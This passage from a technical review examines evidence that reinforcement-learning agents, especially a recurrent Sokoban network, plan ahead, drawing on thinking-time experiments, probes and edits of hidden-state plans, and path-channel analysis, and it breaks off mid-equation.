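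Some of this likeness comes from the design, since rollouts trace paths and occur only while the agent is stationary. The rat data also can't show that replay changes the choice, because a rat that already tends to go the right way might both replay that path and take it. And replay is not always planning. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After the outcome, people tended to replay paths they had recently visited less, which the researchers interpret as preserving memories.

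Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar's networks relied most on rollouts early in training and became more reflexive with experience. Hanna and Corrado explain why this might happen in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025). They study actions that change only an agent's internal "thought state" and earn no reward. An optimal policy never takes such actions, because they only delay the reward. But during learning, the agent may take one if it would do better from the new thought state than from the current one.

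In one example, an agent moves along a row of ten squares. In one thought state it habitually walks away from the goal, and in the other it walks towards it. During training, the agent first learns to switch thought states and later learns to walk to the goal without switching. It gains from "thinking" although it never predicts or compares routes, so a benefit from extra thinking does not by itself show that an agent plans.

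### A forager whose future position can be decoded

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, present a harder case because their agents have no built-in planning. They trained model-free agents with 512 gated recurrent units to survive in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid where an agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

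In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to known food patches by direct routes. Across 7,978 choices by five agents, they favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and slightly avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops. Memory clearly guides the successful agents, but a fixed rule for ranking remembered patches could produce these preferences without the agents comparing routes.

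To look for plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions, relative to its starting point, from its current hidden state. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, the decoders beat a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as support for the view that the agent can remember and plan over long horizons.

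That baseline reflects how far agents usually move, but not which way a particular agent is heading. Several things other than a plan could therefore help a decoder to beat it:

- **Momentum.** If the hidden state contains position p and velocity v, then p + v · Δt is a good guess for the position Δt steps later. Standing still helps too, and the agents slept on about a quarter of their steps.
- **Habit.** The agents periodically returned to their starting point, so a decoder could do better just by guessing that a distant agent will soon be closer to it.
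- **Memory.** If the hidden state stores the location of a favourite patch, a decoder can learn that the agent tends to end up there, even if the network represents no journey.

The decoders reached similarly far into the past and the future, as we would expect if the hidden state stored only the current position and the agent moved smoothly. But they relied on partly different units for past and future positions, especially over longer intervals, so the hidden state probably contains more than the current position. The extra information could be a plan, but it could also be a heading or the location of a patch.

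Decoding future positions also depended on an additional objective that trained the network to report its current position. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but still moved in much the same way. Their characteristic movements therefore do not require future positions to be linearly decodable, and training on reward alone did not make those positions decodable.

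A better test would give the baseline the agent's position, recent movements and known patches, and look at moments just before the agent changes direction. Researchers could then edit the hidden state to see whether the agent heads for a different patch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used decoding, choice statistics and retrained variants, none of which replaces such an edit.

The same problem arises in Sokoban. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, hidden activations moderately improved predictions of the next five moves for a DRC agent, but also for a feedforward agent classed as non-planning. The activations may contain plans, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The "non-planning" label is uncertain, since Bush and colleagues later reported evidence of planning in another feedforward Sokoban agent. Simulating either agent's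 policy in an accurate learned world model predicted its moves better than explicit planners' plans predicted theirs, so an agent can be highly predictable without storing a plan.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The agent plans" combines several claims, and evidence for one may leave the others open:

1. **A future is represented.** A probe must read later actions or their effects from the hidden state, and do better than baselines that know the observation, recent movement and habits. A checklist for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also requires predictions several steps ahead, not only of the next action.
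2. **The agent uses it.** Editing the represented future must change later behaviour in the predicted way. An agent with a memorised route meets this condition and the previous one, which together make a causally represented plan.
3. **The agent evaluates alternatives.** There must be more than one candidate, and the choice must depend on how good their predicted outcomes are. The checklist looks for plans that change when the current route is infeasible or inferior. That is weaker evidence than finding the comparison itself, since a rule that deletes blocked routes would also change the plan.
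4. **The agent predicts consequences.** Something inside the network must link actions to their effects, and changing that link should change the plans. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found connections that encode how each move changes a position, which they regard as part of a learned model of the game.

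## Thinking time as evidence of planning in Sokoban

The first evidence that the Sokoban network plans came from its behaviour. When Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC network, they deliberately avoided defining planning by an agent's inner workings. A definition that requires explicit look-ahead would exclude a deep network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, even though the network would show the same foresight as the program. They therefore asked whether their agent behaves as a planner should.

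### Three behavioural tests

Guez and colleagues expected a planner to do three things:

1. Cope with new situations, because it can work out an answer instead of having to remember one.
2. Learn from little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the right move in every position.
3. Perform better when it has more time to think.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" compared the DRC network with six other agents on unfiltered test levels. One of the six was I2A, the agent with a learned simulator that Weber and colleagues built.

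| Agent | Design | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent layers that keep the layout of the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep feedforward network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Simpler feedforward network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned simulator | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent layers with a flat list of numbers as memory | 5% | 74% |
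| ATreeC | Built-in tree of imagined moves | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Built-in procedure for computing the value of each square | 12% | 56% |

The DRC network learned much faster than the others. But the two lowest-scoring agents have structures copied from planning algorithms, and a network with no memory came second, so a high score is poor evidence of planning. The unfiltered levels are also so easy that they barely separate the best agents. In a 2024 replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, a ResNet was 1.4 percentage points behind the DRC network on unfiltered levels but 17 points behind on medium ones.

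To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one pass per action, did 33.5 points worse. They also took networks trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 points and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. Weber and colleagues had reported a drop of 34 points for their agent.

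Good heuristics could explain part of this. The network applies the same filters at every square, so what it learns about a box beside one wall also applies to a seventh box beside another. Heuristics can't explain all of it, because DRC(1,1) is also convolutional and generalised much less well. The extra layers and passes clearly help, but these two tests don't show what the network computes with them.

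### What a few extra steps change

For the third test, Guez and colleagues took trained networks and made them do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level. During these thinking steps, the board stays the same while the hidden state keeps changing. The networks then solved about 5% more levels, averaged over five networks that were each tested on the same 5,000 levels. An LSTM with a flat memory did not improve, so extra running time doesn't help every recurrent network.

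A policy without memory gives the same output whenever it sees the same board, so waiting can't help it. The improvement must therefore come from changes in the DRC network's hidden state.

In the replication, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps let their network solve an extra 4.7% of medium levels, and that the gain was slightly smaller at sixteen. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also describe a rise up to six steps, then a plateau or slight decline. In their 2025 paper on path channels, however, Taufeeque and colleagues write that Guez and colleagues obtained the 4.7% gain by showing the network the first observation ten times. This seems to combine two results. Guez and colleagues used up to ten steps and reported a gain of about 5%, while the 4.7% and the six steps come from the replication.

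The gain is also a net figure, since with six thinking steps the network newly solved 6.87% of all levels but newly failed 2.23%. It solved others both times, with a higher return on 19% of all levels and a lower return on 5%. A search that kept its best plan so far should not lose levels by running longer, so the network uses extra time less reliably than such a search would. This may be because, during training, it never saw the same board several times while its actions were ignored.

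Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Thinking time was also especially helpful on levels where an obvious early push is a mistake. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without any, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no time to think. In one of these levels, the network without thinking time began by pushing one box a square to the right, then blocked the second box's route while trying to deliver a third. After six thinking steps, it delivered the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

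Some of this benefit may come from preventing a disastrous move while the hidden state is still nearly empty. But even without thinking steps, the network took more than six steps on average to place its first box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think the extra time also helps it find a better solution in many cases.

### How the effect develops in training

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect of thinking time during training by subtracting the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of a two-billion-step run. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

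Their explanation is that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels and learned to find time for thinking by itself when needed. A simpler possibility is that thinking had fewer failures left to correct. The network solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end of training, so its failures fell by more than half. The hard levels left more room for improvement.

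Bush and colleagues found a similar early onset in their own agent. They saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The copies that benefited most were also the ones in which probes could best decode the agent's future moves. We would expect this if the agent used the time to improve a plan. But many abilities improve early in training, so two of them may rise together without one causing the other.

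### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. This looks wasteful, because a four-step loop incurs 0.4 in penalties and delays every later reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and counted 13,702 separate loops on the medium validation levels. Most started within the first five steps. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3.

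Early loops make sense if the agent needs time to think, since one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this and found that thinking while standing still can replace most of the loops. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the loops in its first five steps disappeared. They also stopped the agent just before each loop and replaced the loop with the same number of thinking steps. In 82.4% of cases, the agent then didn't start another loop for at least as many steps as the replaced loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it also spent at least 30 steps following the same path as it had after walking the loop.

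The plans that probes read from the hidden state also improved faster during loops. Their F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step in loops and by 0.84 at similar times in levels without a loop. However, the agent probably loops on levels where its first plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve, so this comparison alone can't show that looping causes the faster improvement.

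The agent may also sometimes loop because it switches routes. In a custom level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, went back to the start and then went left. Thinking steps would remove such loops too, if they gave the agent time to settle on a route before moving. The network also doesn't seem to represent whether it is pacing. A probe for pacing had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always guessing "yes".

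We can therefore be fairly confident that loops give the network useful computing time, but less confident that it has learned to loop for that purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the ResNet almost never loops, since without memory it would repeat the loop forever, so training can remove loops when they harm performance enough. The loops that remain in the DRC network may do more good than harm, or may do too little harm for training to eliminate them.

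### Letting a deep heuristic finish

Thinking time may help only because the network needs more layers than it can run in one step. Each step runs nine recurrent layers, so six thinking steps add 54. The extra layers could let it detect more complicated patterns, as a deeper feedforward network might, without considering any future actions.

There is good evidence that extra steps can substitute for layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with the same amount of computation per step but different numbers of layers. Only some agents had memory, meaning that they carried their hidden state from step to step. With the smallest compute budget, the best agent with memory had four layers, while the best one without it had eight and still did much worse. With the largest budget, agents with memory stopped improving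 at two to four layers, while those without it were still improving at sixteen.

Anokhin and colleagues also used probes to compare two-layer and four-layer agents, both with memory. At first, the probes recovered more of the four-layer agent's future moves. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and the two agents performed almost equally well. A shallow agent can thus use several steps for computation that a deeper one does in one.

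The original study provides similar evidence. A DRC network with nine different layers and one pass per action solved 94% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3), trained on the same levels, solved 91.5%. Good play therefore does not require running the same few layers repeatedly, which might be necessary if the network had to repeat one search procedure many times.

Taufeeque and colleagues offer what they regard as weak evidence against one version of the rival explanation, in which the extra steps only let information travel farther across the board. Pool-and-inject already carries information across the whole board at each tick, and the ResNet, which uses information from much farther away in a single step, plays worse.

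Levels with longer solutions tend to need more thinking time, which suggests that the network is not using a heuristic of fixed length, since that should finish after the same number of steps on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to play on boards larger than 10 by 10, and tried up to 128 thinking steps. For most collections of levels, there was no further benefit beyond two to four steps. But the network solved one very difficult level only after 128 steps, equivalent to 1,152 recurrent layers. This could be a lucky exception, particularly since the network solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

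Running extra layers is compatible with planning, because a planning procedure also consists of layers of computation and may also be unfinished when the agent has to move. Anokhin and colleagues interpret their result as planning that continues across steps. The extra-layers explanation is an alternative to planning only if it specifies what the layers compute, and measuring how many layers help doesn't show that.

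### The comparison with A* search

Checking which levels take the policy longest could tell us more about its computation. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the levels with A* search, a standard method that keeps a list of positions it could explore next. At each step, it expands the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves still needed. Their estimate added up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions A* expands measures how much searching a level takes with this method.

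If the network ran a search similar to A*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation overall, although they report a weak one in their appendix among the levels that needed the most thinking. They suggest that the network and A* use different heuristics.

This is evidence against a search that explores positions in roughly the same order as A*, but not against every kind of search. With a better estimate of the remaining distance, a search could easily solve a level that is hard for this version of A*. A method that considers many squares at once could also take very different amounts of time from A*. A long corridor makes a solution long but gives A* few alternatives to explore, while an open room may have a short solution and thousands of positions to check. A network that extended a route one square at a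 time would need longer for the corridor than for the room, which would fit both the link with solution length and the lack of a link with A*.

In one level from the medium training set, the agent put a box on a target, removed it to put a second box there, and kept swapping the two indefinitely. A search over whole solutions should reveal that both boxes can't use the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues, who saw this failure only rarely, compare it to Sussman's anomaly, a classic weakness of planning programs that handle each part of a goal separately. The failure is evidence against a thorough search, but either a crude planner or a set of reflexes could produce it.

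### Two computations with the same behaviour

Behaviour can show that the network uses its memory for useful computation before the first push, and that this computation takes time and reduces short-sighted mistakes, but not that it forms a sequence of future actions. The maze with squares S, A and G above B, C and D illustrates why. The agent that follows a stored map of values to the food at G could instead compute the map afresh each time it plays. G would start with a value of 1, and at each pass every other square would get 0.9 times the highest value among its neighbours.

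Suppose the passage between A and G is closed and the agent is at S. After one pass only D has a value, after two passes C also has one, and after three B does too. Until then the agent has no reason to go down rather than right. It therefore benefits from waiting, needs to wait longer when the route is longer, and might wander back and forth if it had to move too soon. A similar calculation over box positions could produce the same pattern in Sokoban.

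Many textbooks would call this calculation planning, because it uses the maze's layout to predict which moves lead to the food. But it never represents "down, right, right, up" as a sequence or compares that route with another. A second agent that extended a route from S one square at a time could take just as long and make the same moves. Before either agent moved, an observer could find the second agent's route stored inside it, but would have to work out the first agent's route from its values.

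## Plans that can be read and changed in the hidden state

Researchers have to guess how a network might store a route before they can look for it. Bush and colleagues guessed that the Sokoban network plans square by square. A move in Sokoban changes only squares close to the player, and the hidden state holds a separate set of numbers for every square, so a plan could consist of labels attached to individual squares.

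### Two facts about every square

They looked for two concepts. For each square, the agent concept is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the box concept is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

For example, an agent might start on square 1 of a five-square corridor, with a box on square 3 and a target on square 5. The agent solves this by moving right three times, ending on square 4. At the start, the agent concept is "from the left" for squares 2, 3 and 4, and "never" for squares 1 and 5. The box concept is "right" for squares 3 and 4 and "never" for the rest. As the agent moves, the labels behind it change to "never".

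The label "never" makes the test more demanding. An agent that follows a map of values has a best move on every square, including squares it will never visit. To predict the labels correctly, a probe must also distinguish squares on the route from those off it.

When Bush and colleagues dropped the directions and had the probes predict just whether the agent would step onto a square again, accuracy rose only slightly, so the hidden state does seem to contain the directions. One-square probes did worse at predicting how the agent would leave a square or where a box would arrive from. This fits the rules of the game, in which the player pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

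### How accurate the probes are

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes from the unfiltered training levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Each of the three layers had its own probes, which read the cell after the last tick. Some probes read one square. Others read a three-by-three area and had 1,440 weights. The baseline probes received the same area of the raw board.

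The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, the table reports F1 scores. The F1 score for each answer combines precision, the fraction of times the probe is right when it gives that answer, with recall, the fraction of true cases it finds. The table shows the average over the five answers, with each weighted equally. A perfect probe would score 100.

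| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent concept, one square | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent concept, three by three | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box concept, one square | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box concept, three by three | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

Including the neighbouring squares adds at most about 8 points when predicting from the hidden state, but more than 20 when predicting from the raw board. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

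The one-square baseline is very weak because its only input is what the square contains, such as a wall or a box. The larger baseline is fairer, and Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with areas of up to 7 by 7 squares. But even the larger baseline is only a linear function of the raw symbols, while the hidden state at one square combines information from the whole board, processed through many layers. Probing an untrained copy of the network would have been a useful extra control.

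When Bush and colleagues laid the decoded directions over the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often covering the whole level early in the episode. Most mistakes were in the agent's own path, especially where it walked without pushing a box. When the agent had five thinking steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate with each tick.

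### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which one box can reach its target by a short or a long route. Each set consists of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option.

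They then made two edits to one layer's cell. The first added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route at every step. The second added the vector for the direction that leads along the long route, either on that route's first square or on the box's starting square, and stopped once the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

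| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's path, but their success rates varied widely. In layer 3, the average was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five vectors, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short path can steer the agent away from it, which leaves only the long one. The edits to the box's route in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

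Without the "never" edits on the short route, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that the agent's path depends more on which squares to avoid.

Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better, which is harder than making it take a worse route. They used 200 further levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the nearer box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. The agent made this mistake in all 200 levels when it had no thinking time, but solved the great majority with a few thinking steps.

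Edits to the hidden state could replace the thinking steps. In one version, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "the agent will step here, into the corridor" at the target by the entrance. This edit did not specify what to do with the box, but the agent responded by pushing the box out of the way, so its planned path affects its plan for the box. The edit was highly successful in layer 2, where directly editing the box's direction did no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, directly editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and changes the box's route in layer 3.

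### When the plans appear in training

Readable plans appeared early in training, at about the same time as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each saved copy of the agent, because the right labels depend on how that copy plays. Most of the improvement in the probes came early in the first 50 million steps of training, though they did somewhat better on the finished agent, after 250 million.

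They then measured how much the decoded plan improved between the first and the fifteenth tick of thinking time. The copies whose plans improved more also solved more extra levels. This is more informative than the timing alone because it concerns the thinking steps themselves. But an agent that plays well also behaves more consistently, which makes its future behaviour easier to predict. The editing experiments are better evidence that the plans matter.

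### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on the network they had released, using ordinary hard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their probes read the cell state and the output of all three layers at each square. The team left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4, and the agent probe had a score of 72.3. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical unfiltered level takes about 30 moves to solve, so this covers many complete solutions.

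They then edited the hidden state at the box's or agent's square, raising the desired direction's score and setting the other answers' scores to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent then acts as the edit indicates.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
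| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent often did not follow edits that would have ruined the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target was elsewhere. An average over all directions counts this sensible behaviour as a failure. For the best case, they tried the three directions the agent had not chosen and counted a success if it followed at least one of them without getting a box stuck in an obvious way.

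However, at least one of three tries would succeed more often than a single try anyway. If each edit of a box direction had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for agent directions. Both figures are close to the measured best cases, so the higher numbers don't by themselves show that the agent was avoiding dead ends. The 49.3% average is a more cautious estimate of how reliably a single edit works.

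According to Taufeeque and colleagues, some edits also failed because they changed the plan at only one square, while the other squares still held the old, contradictory plan. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. In a nearly empty level, for instance, it followed the box probe's vectors for four steps and then switched to a simpler route. Where two routes were equally good, editing only the first step was enough to keep the agent on the route the researchers had chosen.

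The low figure for agent directions seems to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent's path more easily than the box's. The difference is probably due to the levels used. In theirs, the agent had to choose between two paths while walking freely. In ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes or getting into position to push them, and the plan for the boxes then largely determines where it walks.

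Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the values of rival plans. A probe that read an entire layer explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the critic's estimate of future reward, but they found no pattern in which different squares held the values of different plans. The probe may just have counted the squares on the agent's planned path, since every step reduces the reward by the same amount.

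### Larger boards and a different output stage

The network's convolutional core can process a board of any size, but its fully connected output stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output stage with probes trained to predict the agent's next move from the last layer at each square. They combined each probe's average output across squares, its maximum output and the share of squares where its output was positive. This replacement chose the same move as the original output stage about 78% of the time on medium levels.

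With this replacement, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares long in both dimensions, and 38 of 203 that exceeded 10 squares in only one. The largest measured 18 by 21 and 14 by 27 squares, almost four times the area of a training level. On levels that fit within the original size, it solved 221 of 486. In a test with long zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones.

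The network solved only 13% of the levels on larger boards, but these levels come from collections made for human players, and the network had been trained on boards of only one size. The result also helps to locate the plan. The network can still solve many levels without its original output stage, which contains most of its parameters, so most of the route-finding must happen in the recurrent core.

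### Channels that need no probe

In the same work, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that single channels predicted the next move about as well as probes that combined all the channels. They also used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations with a small number of active features, but everything these revealed was at least as clear in individual channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this up in 2025 by inspecting all 96 channels of the three layers' outputs. In a path channel, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. A researcher who corrects for the channel's offset can read the plan from it without training anything.

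| Group | What high activity marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, at every square | 4 |
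| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing clear | 21 |

The 59 path channels consist of the box, agent and combined groups. Some box and agent channels are accurate for about the next ten steps, while others predict moves from ten steps ahead to the end of the episode. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, because the network can store the later move in a long-term channel while a short-term channel holds the earlier one.

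Because people assigned these labels by eye, Taufeeque and colleagues checked them with a regression that predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's actual future moves. The predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the box channels and 50.8% with the agent channels. When the regression used only the current board, the reported correlations were below 20% for every channel. Such low correlations are expected for the path channels but hard to reconcile with the channels that mark targets, since a target's position is part of the current board.

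The network might recompute its route from the board at every step, in which case the stored path would not matter. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous value of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the remaining channels. These channels can still take part in the current computation, but they can't carry a plan over from earlier steps.

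- Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%.
- Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.
- Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just a matter of how many channels they erased.

This is the clearest evidence that the network depends on a stored path, but the network may also recompute part of its plan, and the loss from the other 37 channels was not negligible. The control matches only the number of channels, so if path channels are usually more active, erasing them would disturb the network more partly for that reason.

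In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, most of the information that persists between steps travels through the layers' outputs rather than their cells. Replacing the cell with its average value at the start of every step reduced the solve rate by only about 21%. When they did the same to each layer's output, the network solved no levels. Bush and colleagues probed and edited the cells of their network, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe cells and outputs as looking very similar.

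They also changed the activity of the labelled channels at 10,000 moments and counted how often this made the agent take a different action that they had chosen.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
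| Along the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Along the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, since these channels hold only the next move and feed the output stage almost directly. For box moves, the channels and the older probe perform about equally, as their margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. The channels have a much clearer advantage for agent moves, though they still succeeded only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to including moments when the agent was pushing a box and these channels had no influence.

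A neat set of channels might be an accident of one training run, so Taufeeque and colleagues wrote an automatic labelling method, based on how well each channel predicts future moves, and applied it to four more separately trained networks with the same design. The method is rough. On the original network, it agreed with the human labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7.

All five networks had both short-term and long-term path channels. The total number of box and agent channels ranged from 28 to 38, averaging about 27 for boxes and 7 for the agent. One network had only two long-term channels, while the others had five each. The representation is therefore a typical result of training this design on Sokoban, but the ablation and editing scores come from the original network alone.

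### Other networks and another game

Reading and changing the DRC network's plans was easier because its hidden state has the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues don't expect this to be true of many other agents, such as those that control simulated robots with fully connected networks. For those agents, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once and might need nonlinear probes, which are more likely to compute the answer instead of reading it from the hidden state.

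Results were less clear in related networks. Bush and colleagues trained one with nine layers and a single tick per action. They could reliably read the agent concept only in layers 8 and 9, and the box concept only in layers 6 to 8. Their edits needed four times the usual strength. Edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. The later layers may therefore hold a copy of the plan that no longer has much influence on the boxes.

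A network can have a readable plan but gain little from thinking time. Probes worked well on a network with one layer and nine ticks per action, and edits to its hidden state steered it, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels.

Feedforward networks also contain readable long-range plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a box probe on a ResNet scored 84.5, close to the DRC network's 86.4, although the levels they used were easier. This probe predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. Unlike the DRC network, which keeps its plan and improves it over several steps, the ResNet has no memory. It must compute its plan again at every step, and the plan doesn't improve during an episode. Bush and colleagues could steer a ResNet of their own most easily by editing its first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers.

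Choosing which concepts to test is also difficult. In Mini PacMan, a maze game with food to collect and ghosts to avoid, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the agent concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The scores were fairly low, and they suspect that this concept only correlates with the real plan, which seemed to run as far as a target such as a power pill. Someone who had tested only the original concept might have concluded that this agent doesn't plan. But trying concepts until one works makes it more likely that a weak success is a coincidence, and they report no edits to this agent's hidden state that could rule that out.

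### AI agents look for the same plans

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, published in October 2026, tests whether investigators can find these plans without being told which concepts to use. The investigators were six AI agents in Station, a simulated research community where agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. They ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no internet access, and were given the research question, the game and a trained agent. The study divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts before the agents began.

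Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They generally found concepts similar to the original ones and could probe for them. They were less successful at using the concepts to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they did not discover that it extends its plans from both ends. Station uses a supervising agent and regular self-assessment to encourage its agents to stay with a line of research. Without these two features, recovery fell to 57.9%, and it fell especially in the editing experiments, which build on earlier probing.

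The rediscovery is not fully independent. The AI models date from 2026 and the original paper from 2025, so the models may have learned about its findings in training. Stephen Chung, one of the new study's two authors, also worked on the original. But recall alone would not explain why other research systems using the same models recovered only 6% to 19%, or why Station's agents missed one of the paper's most striking results. Judging by their records, the less successful systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, which hindered their later attempts to study and edit plans.

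## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and chooses plans

The network stores a route in its path channels as a chain of active squares, which it has to build from a picture of the board. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the path-channels paper, uses the network's weights to explain how it builds this chain. The weights, which are the same on every board, show how activity at one square produces activity at the next, whereas probes had only shown which squares were active at a given moment.

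### Starting a route and making it longer

The network's encoder has no nonlinear step, so its two layers can be merged with the input weights of any gate in the recurrent layers into a single 9 by 9 filter from the image to the gate. For a channel that represents "push right", this filter adds activity to squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. Short pieces of route therefore appear beside the boxes and targets as soon as the network receives the board. The player's position starts pieces of route in the same way.

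The recurrent layers then lengthen these pieces with 3 by 3 filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. Each kernel connects one path channel to another. A box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, so the forward kernel adds "right" activity there too. The backward kernel adds it to the square on the left, from which a push would bring a box to the current square. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a route turn corners. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

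Leaving out the gates and the duplicate channels, the new activity of "right" at square x is roughly

right(x) = a · right(x − 1) + b · right(x + 1) + c · turns(x) − d · rivals(x) + board(x)

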